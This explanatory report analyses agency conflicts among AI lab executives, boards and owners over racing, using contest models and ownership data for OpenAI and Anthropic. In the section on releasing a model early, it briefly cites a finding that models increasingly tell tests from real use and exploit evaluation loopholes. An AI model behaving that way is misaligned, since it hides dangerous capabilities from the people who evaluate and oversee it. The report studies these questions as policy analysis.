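# Agency conflicts between AI lab executives, boards and owners over racing

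## What is an agency conflict in an AI lab?

An agency conflict arises when one person acts on behalf of another and the two want different things. Economists call the first person the agent and the second the principal. A lawyer is an agent for a client, and a chief executive is an agent for shareholders. The same relationship exists among the people who run, oversee and finance frontier AI labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI that build the most capable AI systems.

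Much of the debate about AI risk concerns racing, which means spending more, moving faster or doing less safety work to reach a capability before rival labs do. Most formal work on AI races treats each lab as one decision-maker with one aim. A real lab has executives, directors and investors, who gain and lose different things from speed. Their disagreements might make the lab race more or less than it would if they all had the same aim.

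### Principals, agents and the cost of delegating

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gave the standard account of agency conflicts. It became the most cited academic article on business (Edmans, *What Stakeholder Capitalism Can Learn from Jensen and Meckling*, 2021). The paper defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people (the principal) engage another person (the agent) to perform a service for them and give the agent some authority to make decisions. If both sides look after their own interests, the agent will not always choose what the principal would have chosen.

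The principal can spend money on watching and steering the agent, which Jensen and Meckling call monitoring, a term they use broadly to include budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules. The agent can also spend resources to guarantee good conduct or to promise compensation for bad conduct, which is called bonding. Some gap usually remains between what the agent does and what would serve the principal best, and the money value of that gap is the residual loss. Agency cost is the sum of monitoring, bonding and residual loss.

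Suppose a homeowner hires an estate agent on a 2 per cent commission, and three more weeks of viewings might raise the price by £10,000. The homeowner would keep £9,800 of that and the agent would get £200 for three weeks' work, so the agent has a good reason to recommend today's offer. The homeowner can ask for a record of every viewing (monitoring), and the agent can agree to give up the fee if the price falls below a certain figure (bonding). The house may still sell for £4,000 less than it could have (the residual loss), even if neither of them lies.

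A better contract would reduce the conflict. To remove it, the contract would have to specify the right decision for every offer in every state of the market, and somebody would have to be able to check afterwards that the estate agent had followed it. Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves some of these cases open. The person on the spot normally decides those cases. Jensen and Meckling reach a similar conclusion by looking at costs. Because monitoring and bonding always cost something, a manager ends up with control over some resources and can use them to suit his or her own preferences.

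The 1976 paper's main example is a founder who sells shares. A founder who owns the whole firm and spends a dollar of its money on a nicer office loses a dollar. One who has sold 5 per cent of the shares loses only 95 cents, and so spends a little more freely. In general, a manager with a fraction α of the shares loses α dollars for each dollar of private benefit, meaning a gain that goes to those in charge rather than to all owners. One such benefit the paper lists is a bigger computer than the firm needs.

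Investors can anticipate the manager's behaviour when they buy shares. Jensen and Meckling prove that if investors' predictions are correct on average, they will pay only what the shares will be worth under that behaviour, so the founder who sells the shares bears the whole expected loss in value. The proof needs strong assumptions (a single financing decision, outside shares without votes, and no monitoring). If the founder's conduct later changed in a way nobody foresaw, the investors would bear the resulting loss.

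Jensen and Meckling thought the most important conflict was probably a loss of effort rather than spending on lavish offices. A manager with a small stake avoids new ventures because learning a new technology is tiring and worrying. So even in the founding paper, a manager's self-interest does not automatically lead to moving faster.

### Releasing a model early

Suppose a lab finishes training a model in March. Its safety staff want six more weeks of tests, but a rival may launch something similar in April, so the chief executive has to choose whether to release the model before the tests are done.

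Launching first may bring the chief executive attention and standing that do not appear in the accounts. It brings the shareholders revenue, along with some risk of lawsuits and lost customers if the model does harm. The chief executive shares in these gains and losses only in proportion to his or her holding, but keeps all of the standing and would take most of the personal blame for a disaster. The chief executive may therefore want to launch earlier than the shareholders would if the standing matters more, or later if the blame does.

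An early release is an agency conflict only if the principal, knowing everything the chief executive knows, would have waited. If the owners would also have released early, the lab has raced without an agency conflict. A delay can also be an agency conflict if the principal, with the same knowledge, would have released sooner.

Even if the board requires every model to pass tests before release, the model may have abilities that nobody thought of when the directors wrote the rule. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed. The board could therefore get much the same summary from an honest chief executive as from an impatient one. The directors can't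 reliably judge the decision by its outcome either, because a reckless release will often turn out fine.

Labs have devices that resemble monitoring and bonding. OpenAI's nonprofit parent can halt a release, according to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, written by critics of the company's restructuring. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage risks as their models improve. Such a framework works somewhat like a bond, though a weak one if the company can rewrite it. Bengio and colleagues report that most risk management in the industry remains voluntary.

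### Labs as single actors

Models of AI races usually treat each lab as a single actor with one set of preferences and one decision to make. Jensen and Meckling criticised economists of their day for treating firms in the same way, as a "black box" that maximises profit. They wrote that a firm "is not an individual" but a legal fiction that ties together contracts among people with conflicting aims. In that sense, a firm's behaviour is like a market's, and few people would describe a market as having preferences.

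*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known race model, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if that number exceeds 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams therefore choose a safety level of one half and run a 50 per cent risk of disaster, while five teams run an 80 per cent risk. If the two teams can see each other's capabilities, their risk rises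 to two thirds. The model treats each company as a single "team" with one capability, one attitude to its rivals and one choice of safety level.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) models two AI companies. Each can cooperate by developing AI responsibly, or defect by cutting that work to go faster. A company cooperates if it expects to gain more from doing so, given how likely it thinks the other is to cooperate. Cooperation is more likely when the companies trust each other, when they gain a lot from mutual cooperation, when a company loses little by cooperating alone and gains little by defecting alone, and when the outcome is bad for everyone if both defect. The model assumes that companies care only about profit. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield do not find this plausible, since companies consist of people who care about what their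 products do, but they keep the assumption as a worst case because they expect that motives other than profit will rarely push against responsible development.

That last step is open to doubt. Besides profit and concern for the public, decision-makers can be motivated by prestige, rivalry and the wish to run something enormous. If those motives are strong, a company that cares only about profit is no longer the worst case.

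The model by Armstrong and colleagues treats each team as a single actor, and its results can depend heavily on that assumption. As before, there are two teams, μ = 1 and nobody knows any capabilities. Suppose that the owners of both labs see a rival's success as halfway between their own success and a disaster (*e* = 0.5), while both chief executives see it as no better than a disaster (*e* = 1). The formula gives full safety if the owners set the safety level, and the 50 per cent risk above if the chief executives set it. If the two attitudes were swapped, the executives would be the careful ones. The numbers are invented, but a model with one *e* for everyone has to leave out this kind of difference. Armstrong and colleagues list several possible refinements, such as different enmities between different teams, but they don't include disagreement within a team.

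Later work has mostly kept the assumption. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the same model with "firms" in place of teams. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) has each lab choose what share of its computing power to put into making models more capable, and none of the four limits he lists concerns conflict inside a lab. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that try to hold each other to a slower pace, and adds a lag between what a firm has built and what outsiders can observe. A longer lag makes cheating more tempting, because the firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Outside shareholders may also learn what the firm has built only after this lag, which would make it harder for them to monitor the executives.

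*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) raises this problem for countries rather than labs. It treats nations as rational actors but acknowledges that many people make real policy, and that their short-term decisions may contradict the nation's long-term interest.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. They chose unsafe development more often when they were behind or after their opponent had chosen it, and their general appetite for risk mattered less. These findings are suggestive at best, because they come from exploratory analyses, and the participants had no owners or directors above them. But if a chief executive reacts to falling behind as these players did, it matters a good deal whether anyone else in the lab can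 influence the decision.

Treating a lab as a single actor keeps the mathematics manageable, and it does little harm when the people in charge gain and lose roughly as the owners do. Whether they do depends partly on who holds which powers, which varies widely between labs.

### Who decides, who oversees and who collects

Frontier labs come in roughly four types.

- A foundation controls OpenAI. Executives run the business, while the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all its directors and can replace them, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*; investors and staff share the returns with the OpenAI Foundation, which has a significant stake of its own.
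- At Anthropic the executives decide and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects and removes a majority of the board, though NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. Shareholders collect the returns, and the seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters.
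- A founder controls SpaceX, the owner of xAI. Elon Musk is its chief executive, and its recent stock market listing concentrated power with him, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reported, so the person who decides also has great influence over those who oversee him, while outside shareholders share in the returns.
- Microsoft's AI division belongs to a widely held company: its head answers to the parent's chief executive, who answers to a board that many scattered shareholders elect, and those shareholders earn a return on the whole company. Google DeepMind is a division too, but the founders of its parent, Alphabet, hold shares with extra votes, so it has something in common with SpaceX.

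The word "principal" fits some of these cases better than others. A lab that is a division of a larger company has two agency relationships, one above the other, and Jensen and Meckling expected agency costs at every level of an organisation. Where a founder has control, the conflict is mainly between the founder and the other shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic differ most from the standard model, because Jensen and Meckling assumed that outside owners care about a firm only for the money it brings them, while the Foundation and the Trust exist to pursue other goals.

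### Owners, mission and society

Whether an executive moves too fast depends on whose interests one considers. The owner benchmark is the speed and spending that would best serve a lab's owners. Unless this report names another benchmark, "more racing" and "less racing" mean more or less speed and spending than the owner benchmark.

A lab may also have a mission, a public purpose it has committed to legally or publicly. According to *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose.

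Society's benchmark includes gains and losses to everyone, and it may differ from the lab's mission. Executives who sincerely believe the world is safer if their lab develops advanced AI first may speed up to serve the mission, but if they are wrong, their mistake harms everyone else.

Some invented figures for the March release show how a launch can benefit the owners but harm society as a whole. Suppose that launching six weeks early earns the owners an extra $3 billion but adds a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would cost them $100 billion and everyone else $400 billion. The owners' expected loss from the accident is $1 billion, so they come out $2 billion ahead. Other people's expected loss is $4 billion, which leaves society $2 billion worse off (ignoring what customers gain from having the model sooner). A chief executive who was perfectly loyal to the owners would launch, because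 waiting would cost them an expected $2 billion, even though it would spare everyone else an expected loss of $4 billion.

At a lab with a mission, that second chief executive may simply be doing the job. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its public purpose may lead it to delay or give up opportunities at a cost to shareholders, NDTV Profit reported. It also says that the interests of the Trust and the co-founders may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The delay still counts as an agency cost on the owner benchmark, but it is harder to call a betrayal when investors read the warning before buying and, if Jensen and Meckling are right about how investors behave, paid less for their shares because of it. The warning does not protect them from an executive who uses the mission to hide a private motive,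 and outsiders may be unable to distinguish that executive from one who is following the mission.

A lab can serve its owners loyally and still be unsafe. Askell and colleagues expect companies to underinvest in preventing harm to third parties, because the companies do not bear the cost. They add that a company can't pay out more than it has, so it may give too little weight to the worst accidents. In the example above, if the owners could lose only $50 billion, the early launch would look even better to them, though the accident would be just as large.

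Gan quantifies this problem in a model where every lab serves its own interest perfectly. Three labs share the danger of a catastrophe, and each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. For that reason alone, a lab will accept a month's delay only if it cuts the risk by three times as much as the labs would require if they chose jointly. Competition for the commercial prize makes the required cut much larger. In his main scenario, the labs get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe; under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is about 6 per cent. Gan takes the 75 per cent as an input from a worked example by forecasters and does not offer it as an estimate. If the initial figure is 25 per cent instead, the common rule reduces the chance to about 4 per cent.

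Even that common rule maximises only the labs' own gains, leaving out consumers and any losses beyond the labs' own stakes. All of the excess speed in Gan's model arises even though no executive is disloyal.

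## Does a manager's self-interest speed up or slow down a race?

Disloyal managers might make Gan's labs race even faster, or they might slow them down. The small model below adds managers to a standard contest from economics and separates the motives that push each way. It is this report's own illustration and uses invented numbers.

### Owners in charge

Two labs spend *x*₁ and *x*₂ on the race. Lab 1 wins with probability *x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂), so a lab that does 60 per cent of the spending has a 60 per cent chance. The winner's owners get a prize *V* and the loser's owners get nothing. Economists call this a Tullock contest. Each unit that either lab spends also adds *d* to the probability of a disaster, which would cost the owners of each lab *L*. Lab 1's owners therefore expect to gain

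*Vx*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − *x*₁ − *dL*(*x*₁ + *x*₂).

If they spend one more unit, they pay 1 in cash and *dL* in expected disaster losses. Their chance of winning rises by *x*₂/(*x*₁ + *x*₂)², and each bit of extra chance is worth *V* times its size. They go on spending until the gain from another unit no longer covers its cost:

*Vx*₂/(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² = 1 + *dL*.

The labs are alike, so in equilibrium (where neither can do better by changing its own spending) both spend the same amount *x*. The fraction *x*₂/(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² becomes 1/(4*x*), which gives

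*x* = *V*/(4(1 + *dL*)).

With no disaster losses, each lab spends a quarter of the prize's value. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) gives the same result for the standard contest and for several other rules that turn effort into a chance of winning. Together the two labs spend half the prize's value, although their chances would be just as good if they had agreed to spend a dollar each.

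### Managers in charge

Now a manager sets each lab's spending. The manager cares about four things:

- a share *a* of whatever the owners gain or lose;
- a private benefit *B* from winning, such as fame;
- a private benefit *e* from each unit spent, because a larger budget brings status (this *e* is not the "enmity" in the model by Armstrong and colleagues);
- an extra personal loss *R* if there is a disaster, such as a ruined career.

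For this manager, winning is worth *aV* + *B*. Another unit of spending costs *a*(1 + *dL*) through the profit share and *dR* in expected personal loss, and gives back *e* in enjoyment. Setting the gain equal to the cost, as the owners did, gives

*x* = (*aV* + *B*)/(4(*a*(1 + *dL*) + *dR* − *e*)).

The formula is easier to read with the top and bottom divided by *a*:

*x* = (*V* + *B*/*a*)/(4(1 + *dL* + (*dR* − *e*)/*a*)).

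The manager behaves like an owner whose prize is larger by *B*/*a* and whose unit cost differs by (*dR* − *e*)/*a*. A small profit share magnifies both differences. A manager with a 2 per cent share weighs a private dollar the same as 50 dollars of the owners' money.

Comparing the two formulas shows that managers race more than owners wish exactly when

*B*/*V* > (*dR* − *e*)/(1 + *dL*).

The left side is the manager's private gain from winning, relative to the owners' prize. The right side is the manager's private cost of spending one more unit, relative to what that unit costs the owners. If managers enjoy spending at least as much as they fear blame, the right side is zero or negative, and any taste for winning makes them race more. Managers hold back only if *dR* is larger than *e* by enough to outweigh *B*. (A manager who finds expansion tiring has a negative *e*, which works in the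 same direction as fear.)

The profit share *a* does not appear in this condition, so it cannot change whether a manager races too much or too little. It does affect the size of the gap between managers and owners.

The spending formula works only while its denominator is positive. If *e* is larger than *a*(1 + *dL*) + *dR*, the manager gains from every extra unit of spending, even if it doesn't improve the lab's chances, and will keep spending until someone imposes a limit.

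### Eager and worried managers

Suppose the prize is $100 billion, each manager has a 2 per cent share and the owners expect no disaster losses (*dL* = 0). The owners would spend $25 billion per lab.

Eager managers value winning at an extra $500 million (*B* = 0.5) and each $1 billion of spending at $2 million (*e* = 0.002). They do not personally fear a disaster. They act as if they were competing for a $125 billion prize with a 10 per cent discount on everything they buy, so they spend $34.7 billion.

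Worried managers have the same tastes, but each $1 billion spent also costs them $10 million in expected personal loss (*dR* = 0.01). This adds 50 percentage points to the cost of a unit, which more than offsets the larger prize, so they spend 22.3. If the expected personal loss were $7 million, they would spend as much as the owners.

In the table, amounts are in billions of dollars. The owners' gain is the expected prize minus spending, before they pay the manager's share.

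| Who runs the labs | Lab 1 spends | Lab 2 spends | Lab 1's owners gain | Lab 2's owners gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners run both | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Eager managers run both | 34.7 | 34.7 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Worried managers run both | 22.3 | 22.3 | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| Eager manager runs lab 1, owners run lab 2 | 33.8 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 17.5 |
| Worried manager runs lab 1, owners run lab 2 | 22.2 | 24.9 | 24.9 | 27.9 |
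| Eager managers with 20 per cent shares run both | 25.9 | 25.9 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

An eager manager harms the other lab's owners much more than his or her own. If only lab 1 has an eager manager, it wins 58 per cent of the time, which nearly makes up for the extra spending. Its owners lose only 0.7, while lab 2's owners lose 7.5. Owners therefore have little reason to restrain their own manager, but they have a strong reason to want the other lab to restrain its manager.

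When worried managers run both labs, both sets of owners end up richer than if they had run the labs themselves, because much of each lab's spending cancels out the other's. If the owners of one lab took back control, they would gain about 0.2, but the other lab's owners would lose much more. An investor with shares in both labs would therefore prefer to keep the worried managers in charge.

Raising the eager managers' share from 2 to 20 per cent cuts their excess spending from 9.7 to 0.9. With a share of only 0.1 per cent, an eager manager's enjoyment of each unit spent would exceed his or her share of the cost, so only a budget limit would stop the spending.

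The owners' own fear of disaster also matters. If *dL* rises above 0.6, the worried managers race more than the owners want. At *dL* = 1, the owners would spend 12.5 and the managers 13.0. Prestige still makes the prize a quarter larger for the managers, but their private worry is now a smaller share of each unit's total cost. The same cautious executive could therefore look too slow to owners who would escape the cost of an accident and too fast to owners who would bear it.

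### Contests with hired agents

No published model of an AI race seems to treat a lab's managers and owners as separate players. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) finds the same gap in most game-theoretic models of competition. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* comes close, noting that a country's ruling party is also playing a game to stay in power.

Contest theory outside AI does have such a split, and in the closest case self-interest slows the contest down. *Contests with Bilateral Delegation* (Baik and Kim, 2014) models two players who each hire a delegate, as two sides in a lawsuit hire lawyers. Each delegate gets a share of the prize for winning and nothing for losing, and bears the whole cost of their own effort. If both players value the prize at *V*, each offers their delegate a third of it, and each delegate puts in effort worth *V*/12. With a prize of 100, that is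 8.3, compared with 25 if the players competed in person.

The formula for managers also gives *x* = 8.3. A delegate with a one-third share would bear a third of each unit's cost if the share alone determined it, but here the delegate bears all of it, so *a* = 1/3, *B* = 0 and *e* = −2/3. The contest slows because the delegates are using their own time, whereas a lab's chief executive races mostly with chips and electricity that the owners pay for. Baik and Kim's result therefore applies better to the reluctance to work that worried Jensen and Meckling than to a decision to build another data centre.

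Baik and Kim contrast their result with those of two 1987 papers, one by Fershtman and Judd and the other by Sklivas. In those models, two firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Both produce more when managers take over, because the owners choose their managers' contracts with the rival in mind.

Owners of AI labs might have a similar reason to deliberately hire an eager manager. *A Model of Strategic Delegation in Contests between Groups* builds on a 1987 result by Dixit. He showed that contestants can have an incentive to commit themselves to more effort, but did not explain how they could do it. One way to make that commitment is to appoint someone who is known to love winning.

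This isn't worthwhile in the two-lab model. Lab 2's best-response spending is highest when lab 1 spends 25, so lab 2 barely changes its spending if lab 1 spends slightly more or less than that.

The result is different with three labs. If owners run all three, each lab spends 22.2 and its owners gain 11.1. If one lab could visibly commit to spending 37.5, each rival would cut back to 18.75, and the committed lab's owners would gain 12.5. But if all three sets of owners choose managers to gain this advantage, each lab spends 26.7 and its owners gain only 6.7. Owners may therefore have wanted some eagerness in their chief executive, even though they would all be better off if no lab had it. This depends on whether rivals can see whom the owners have hired and on what terms. Baik and Kim cite earlier work in which the strategic advantage can disappear when contracts are secret.

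### Changing the assumptions

In the model, each unit of spending costs the same however much a lab buys. Real labs probably pay more for chips, power and loans as they expand. Suppose the cost of another unit rises in proportion to spending, at a rate that still leads the owners to choose 25. Eager managers then spend 29.2 instead of 34.7, and worried managers 23.4 instead of 22.3, so both move closer to the owners' choice but stay on the same side of it. The sign condition still holds if 1 + *dL* is replaced by the cost of the last unit the owners would buy.

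The assumption of a single prize matters more, because managers' private motives have the most effect when coming first is worth little commercially. In a real race, a lab that comes second can still have a good business. If second place is worth 50, the owners are competing only for the difference between 100 and 50, and they spend 12.5. Fame may still go entirely to the winner, so *B* stays the same. Eager managers then spend 20.8, two thirds more than the owners want, and even the worried managers spend too much, at 13.4.

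Gan also lets every surviving lab keep some value, and in his model a modest taste for winning has a larger effect. Competition for the prize already accounts for most of the pressure on each lab. The three labs in his model put half of their computing power into making models more capable. If prestige made the prize a quarter larger for their managers, his equilibrium condition implies that this share would rise to more than three quarters, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from an assumed 75 per cent to over 79 per cent.

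His results also suggest that one cautious executive would help, but only partly. If one lab cuts its research to the very low level a common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. That is about a quarter of the improvement the common rule would bring.

In the small model everyone also knows *d*, the danger that each unit adds, but in practice managers may misjudge it. If worried managers think *d* is half its true size, their expected personal loss per unit falls from 0.01 to 0.005, below the break-even point of 0.007, and they spend 27.2. Owners who see only the spending could easily mistake this error for ambition.

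Finally, the labs choose once and never react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed at any time. The danger depends on how far the leading firm's capability has moved ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research improves. The paper focuses mainly on equilibria in which each firm responds only to the current state of the race. When the danger is low, racing is the only such equilibrium. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can pace themselves, pausing until safety catches up. In between, both are possible.

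Patience makes pacing easier to sustain, so a manager who expects to leave in three years might race where patient owners would pause. A manager with a lot to lose personally might do the reverse. In the middle range, though, managers with identical motives could end up in either pattern, so no simple condition on *B*, *e* and *R* would determine which one occurs.

The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* included something like *R*. Each unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback if that player won or tied, and the experimenters varied the size of this risk. Players tended to take more risks when they were behind, a reaction that a one-shot model cannot include.

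### When labs choose safety as well as spending

More spending does not always mean less safety. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, competitors choose only how safe to be. Private motives enter the model through enmity, which compares how much worse a rival's success is than one's own with how much worse a disaster is than one's own success.

In the earlier example, the two labs' owners have an enmity of 0.5 and choose full safety. If managers get prestige from winning that widens both gaps by 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.75 and from 1 to 1.25, their enmity is 0.75/1.25, or 0.6. Safety falls to 83 per cent, which leaves a 17 per cent chance of disaster. If each manager would also personally lose 0.25 in a disaster, whichever lab caused it, enmity returns to 0.5 and the labs choose full safety again. As in the spending model, whether managers' self-interest speeds up or slows down the race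 depends on the balance between prestige and personal fear.

A taste for large budgets has a less predictable effect on safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. (This is Mckay Jensen, not the Michael Jensen who wrote with Meckling.) Relative performance decides who wins, as in the small model. The paper's "principal" is someone who influences the price of computing power, such as a government, rather than an owner.

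A manager who enjoys *e* from each unit of computing power would behave in that model exactly like a developer who gets a discount of *e*/*a* per unit. Jensen and colleagues found that when developers are identical, a lower price reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β and increases it if θ is smaller. Here α measures how strongly safety responds to computing power, β does the same for performance, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Two labs whose managers enjoy computing power could therefore spend more and be safer, if better models are not much harder to make safe.

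A discount for one developer can reduce or increase safety, depending on its size. When better performance makes safety much harder, a small discount reduces safety, but a very large one brings the chance of a safe outcome close to 100 per cent because the favoured developer gets so far ahead that it can be careful without losing its lead. This doesn't justify hiring a manager who spends recklessly, since a real manager has to find the money first.

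In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If a lab's total budget is fixed, a manager's enjoyment of the lab's size doesn't affect this choice, and only the manager's private stakes in winning and in disaster matter. Above a critical market size, firms in the model race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. The model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Managers who also want personal glory might keep racing in a market where their owners would stand to lose from winning.

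The personal risk needed to make people careful varies a good deal between models. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who gradually copy whichever strategy does well. Unsafe developers work faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Suppose the prize is large, the race is short and unsafe work is one and a half times as fast. Developers as a group do better with safety once the chance of a setback exceeds 33 per cent, but safe behaviour spreads on its own only above 78 per cent. Between those figures, unsafe behaviour prevails even though everyone would be better off without it.

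A follow-up paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), models a race in which safe developers can punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, but slow themselves down too. When the prize is large and the punishment stops both sides, safe development prevails throughout that range. But these penalties are between rival developers, and an owner who wanted to discipline a manager would need different ones.

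It also matters whether a disaster hurts everyone or falls mainly on the person who took the risk. In the small model a larger shared loss *L* always slows the owners, because every unit they hold back makes a disaster less likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the opposite for a race in which the winner gets a huge prize and everyone else gets little. In that race, a higher shared risk widens the range of conditions in which rational actors deploy a system even when its risk-adjusted value is negative. A lab that expects its rival to go ahead anyway can't escape the shared risk by waiting. Well-designed private liability does deter unsafe deployment in that model.

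A manager's personal loss *R* resembles private liability because it falls on one person. But *R* is only the loss beyond what others suffer, so it would be zero in a catastrophe that killed everyone, and nobody would be left to assign blame. Fear of blame should therefore be strongest for accidents that people survive and can trace to one lab. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* partly addresses this problem for liability by arguing that deterring smaller disasters also makes existential ones less likely, since both stem from the same failure to align a system with human aims. For a worried chief executive, this holds only if the precautions that prevent an embarrassing accident would also prevent a fatal one.

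## What do the owners of AI labs want?

In the small model, each lab's owners want only to maximize that lab's profit. Few of the large shareholders in OpenAI or Anthropic fit that description. Some also own part of a rival, some sell the labs computing power, and a charitable foundation controls OpenAI. An executive who looks too slow to one of these owners may look too fast to another, so the owner benchmark depends on the choice of owner.

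### What each kind of owner gains from speed

Venture investors buy shares in young companies and make their money when they sell. Menlo Ventures put about $1 billion into Anthropic and had a stake worth $14 billion by the time the company listed in November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. A venture fund usually has to return its investors' money within about ten years, and it expects many of its companies to fail. It therefore gains from anything that raises a lab's value soon, and has little reason to care about harm that comes after it sells. Few of Anthropic's early backers have sold their stakes. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reported that existing shareholders sold only about $2 billion of stock in the $81 billion offering.

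A lab that expands fast will certainly buy more from the cloud and chip companies that own part of it, and their stakes in it may also become more valuable. Seven technology companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside its listing, with Google and Nvidia taking $10 billion each. Five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

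Index funds own a slice of almost every listed company, so they gain much more when AI as a whole makes money than when one lab beats another. Other large investors may end up in a similar position. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicted that most institutions would "effectively index" the big AI companies instead of picking a winner.

Founders have most of their wealth in one lab, so they gain nothing from a rival's success. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders is worth over $20 billion, and they have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. The pledge weakens the motive of personal consumption, but founders may still want more money to give to causes they support.

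The OpenAI Foundation has a similar problem. Its mission could justify slowing down, but it owns a stake in OpenAI, so a higher valuation gives it more to spend on that mission.

### Owning part of the rival

The contest model can include an investor with shares in both labs. Let *s* be the weight that lab 1's owner gives to lab 2's profit. An investor with 10 per cent of lab 1 and 2 per cent of lab 2 gets 10 cents from a dollar of profit at the first and 2 cents from a dollar at the second, so *s* is 0.2. Leaving disasters aside, this owner wants lab 1 to maximise

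*Vx*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − *x*₁ + *s*(*Vx*₂/(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − *x*₂).

Whenever lab 1 wins the prize, lab 2 loses it, so the owner values a win at only (1 − *s*)*V*. Another unit of spending still costs 1. If both labs have owners like this, the earlier calculation gives

*x* = (1 − *s*)*V*/4.

With a prize of $100 billion, each lab's spending falls from $25 billion to $20 billion at *s* = 0.2, and its profit rises from $25 billion to $30 billion. At *s* = 1, the owner doesn't care which lab wins and would prefer that neither spent anything.

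The risk of disaster strengthens the effect, because an owner of both labs suffers both labs' losses. Spending becomes (1 − *s*)*V*/(4(1 + (1 + *s*)*dL*)). If *dL* is 0.5, raising the weight *s* from 0 to 0.2 cuts spending by a quarter, from 16.7 to 12.5.

If only lab 1's owner has a stake in the rival, the benefits go mostly to lab 2. Without disasters, lab 1 spends 19.8 and lab 2 spends 24.7. Lab 1's profit falls by 0.3, while lab 2's rises by 5.9. Overlapping stakes can therefore slow a race but also create a new conflict among a lab's shareholders, since a shareholder who owns only lab 1 would object.

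### Who owns what in OpenAI and Anthropic

Four large technology companies matter most here. The table shows their positions after Anthropic's listing.

| Company | Stake in Anthropic | Stake in OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6 per cent, without votes | $15 billion of shares, with $35 billion more promised |
| Google | 13.4 per cent, without votes | None reported |
| Microsoft | Below 5 per cent, including $1 billion bought at the listing | About 27 per cent |
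| Nvidia | Below 5 per cent, including $10 billion bought at the listing | Invested in the $110 billion funding round of February 2026 |

*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the percentages for Amazon and Google from Anthropic's final prospectus. Amazon also holds notes convertible into shares. Full conversion would take its stake to 23.6 per cent, but the terms allow conversion only while the stake is at or below 12 per cent. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes Amazon's quarterly report on the OpenAI shares. Microsoft's 27 per cent counts securities that could convert into ordinary shares, according to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of Microsoft's quarterly report. Nvidia does not need to list each private holding on its balance sheet, but the total rose from $22.3 billion to $51.2 billion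 in the six months to July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026).

Amazon has the clearest overlap. In April 2026, some OpenAI shareholders were discussing a listing at around $850 billion, according to The Decoder's *Some OpenAI shareholders reportedly question whether Altman can steer the company*. At that valuation, $15 billion buys about 1.8 per cent of OpenAI. When considering what Anthropic should do, Amazon would then give OpenAI's profit a weight of 1.8/14.6, or about 0.12. If both labs' owners had that weight, each lab in the model would spend 22 instead of 25. If Amazon bought the other $35 billion of shares at the same valuation, its weight would rise to 0.4, and if both labs' owners had that weight, each lab would spend 15.

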